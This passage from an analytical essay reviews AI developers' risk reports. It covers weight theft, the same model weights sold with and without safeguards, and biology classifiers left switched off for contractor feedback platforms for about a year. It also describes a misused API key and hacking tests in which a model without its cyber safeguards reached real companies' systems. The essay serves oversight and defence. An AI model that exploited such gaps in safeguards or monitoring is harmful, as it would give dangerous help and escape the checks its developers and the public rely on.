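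Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent, because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies and thinks attackers may benefit from better AI sooner than defenders do. It also says that when a company checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, misusing the model through the company's own service becomes harder, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. Better classifiers may therefore push some attackers towards theft, which a developer would miss if it assessed its classifiers and its security separately.

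### The same weights with and without safeguards

Anthropic kept this position on novel weapons in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to the public and offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two says that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, a judgement Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty". An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted how much this finding depends on tests that take a lot of expert labour. Such tests can be more realistic than automated ones, but they are slow, which makes them harder to repeat on a version with hostile training.

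Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. This lets Anthropic train one model and give each customer as much access as it thinks safe. But anyone who steals the weights of Fable 5.1, the public product, also gets everything that Mythos 5.1 can do, so Anthropic has to protect every machine that runs Fable 5.1 as carefully as it would protect Mythos 5.1. The developer described earlier, which filtered dangerous knowledge out of most copies and kept the capable version in one place, would have fewer valuable copies to guard.

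Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to learn what the model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public can get from it, a distinction that is easy to miss in a system card. An assessor who presumes theft should use the Mythos 5.1 results, and ignore the Fable 5.1 results, for any attacker who could have the weights.

### Exposure without theft

The August report also disclosed that people had used Anthropic's models without some of the usual safeguards, although nobody had stolen anything. Anthropic pays outside companies whose contractors talk to a model and rate its answers. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

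A setting meant for internal use caused this by turning off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic says many of these companies could not have screened out even a would-be attacker with basic technical training, and thinks such a person could probably have been hired.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had typed for misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have had either harmless or harmful uses.

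Anthropic concludes that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of help. The review is decent evidence, but the length of the conversations is weaker. The figures average about 2,660 exchanges per person, and someone could spread a long project over many short chats. An automated review might also miss a question that looks harmless on its own.

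Anthropic has since raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report did not count the feedback platforms as a way to get dangerous help. Anthropic had reported up to 10,000 classifier exemptions for a life sciences company and a few hundred for others, as well as government users with security clearances. Contractors on the feedback platforms outnumbered the exempt users outside government by about five to one.

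Anthropic also had a system that sent the same test prompts through its own service and two cloud platforms to check that each blocked the same content. Such a test can only find failures in the places it covers, so a developer needs a list of every way to reach the model, just as it needs a list of every copy of the weights. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

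The separate misuse of an API key, described earlier, was much smaller, and again nobody took any weights. It exposed Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, this access ran through a supplier's systems, not Anthropic's main service.

The hacking tests that went wrong in 2026 are another example. Anthropic had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for those tests, so the model reached real companies' systems without them.

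In all these cases, the developer could still close the access, turn the filters back on and search the old conversations, none of which it could have done with a stolen copy. The contractors also couldn't retrain the model. But for an attacker who only wanted answers, the missing filters may have been almost as useful as a theft, and far easier to exploit. A reviewer should therefore record whether each class of attacker could reach the model with its safeguards off, as well as whether it could take the weights. Until April 2026, amateurs could probably reach the model with its safeguards off, even though Anthropic's security would probably have stopped them from stealing anything.

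### OpenAI's different gap

Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. A slower release does little to stop an intelligence service from stealing the weights, so a reviewer would still need to know which attackers could get past OpenAI's security and what they could do with Astra.

OpenAI's best public evidence on what an attacker could do with stolen weights is still its study of gpt-oss, a different and much older model. That study is a better test than any Anthropic has published, though Anthropic is more open about which attackers might steal its models. Presumed exposure would require each company to publish such a test, and to be that open about attackers, for its strongest models.

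### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic leaves some details out of the public versions of its reports for safety reasons. In February, it removed a section on safeguards, an appendix, one of the eight routes to a known weapon and some details about trusted users. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it withheld caveats on six of its ten main security controls without identifying the six. It also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring of its own models, to keep them out of search engines and training data.

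Much of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help a thief. But a hidden caveat could change the answer to the first question on the checklist. For example, if a limit on outgoing data didn't apply at one cloud provider, an outsider reading the public version would overestimate the protection. Only one of the ten controls carried a redaction note in February. The number may have increased since then because Anthropic described the weaknesses more fully in the private version, and not necessarily because security got worse.

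An independent reviewer can find problems that the company's own staff overlook. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence in February, but found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That review did not cover weapons or weight security, and MCNAIR's review covered weapons but considered only the public evidence.

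Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web reports that the trust had not asked for one in August. Anthropic did use a copy of Mythos 5 to check part of the draft against internal messages, documents and code, which took 24 minutes. The review included the criticism that Anthropic had removed one incident entirely when it could have given a less detailed account. That criticism was useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but a review by a company's own model is not independent.

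An outside reviewer with full access could read the caveats on the six controls and check whether Anthropic has good evidence that it would stop an organised criminal group from stealing the weights. The reviewer could also ask Anthropic to repeat the novel-weapons tests on a version of the model with the removed biology data trained back in. If that version still fell well short of helping a weapons programme, Anthropic would have a strong argument that does not depend on its security.
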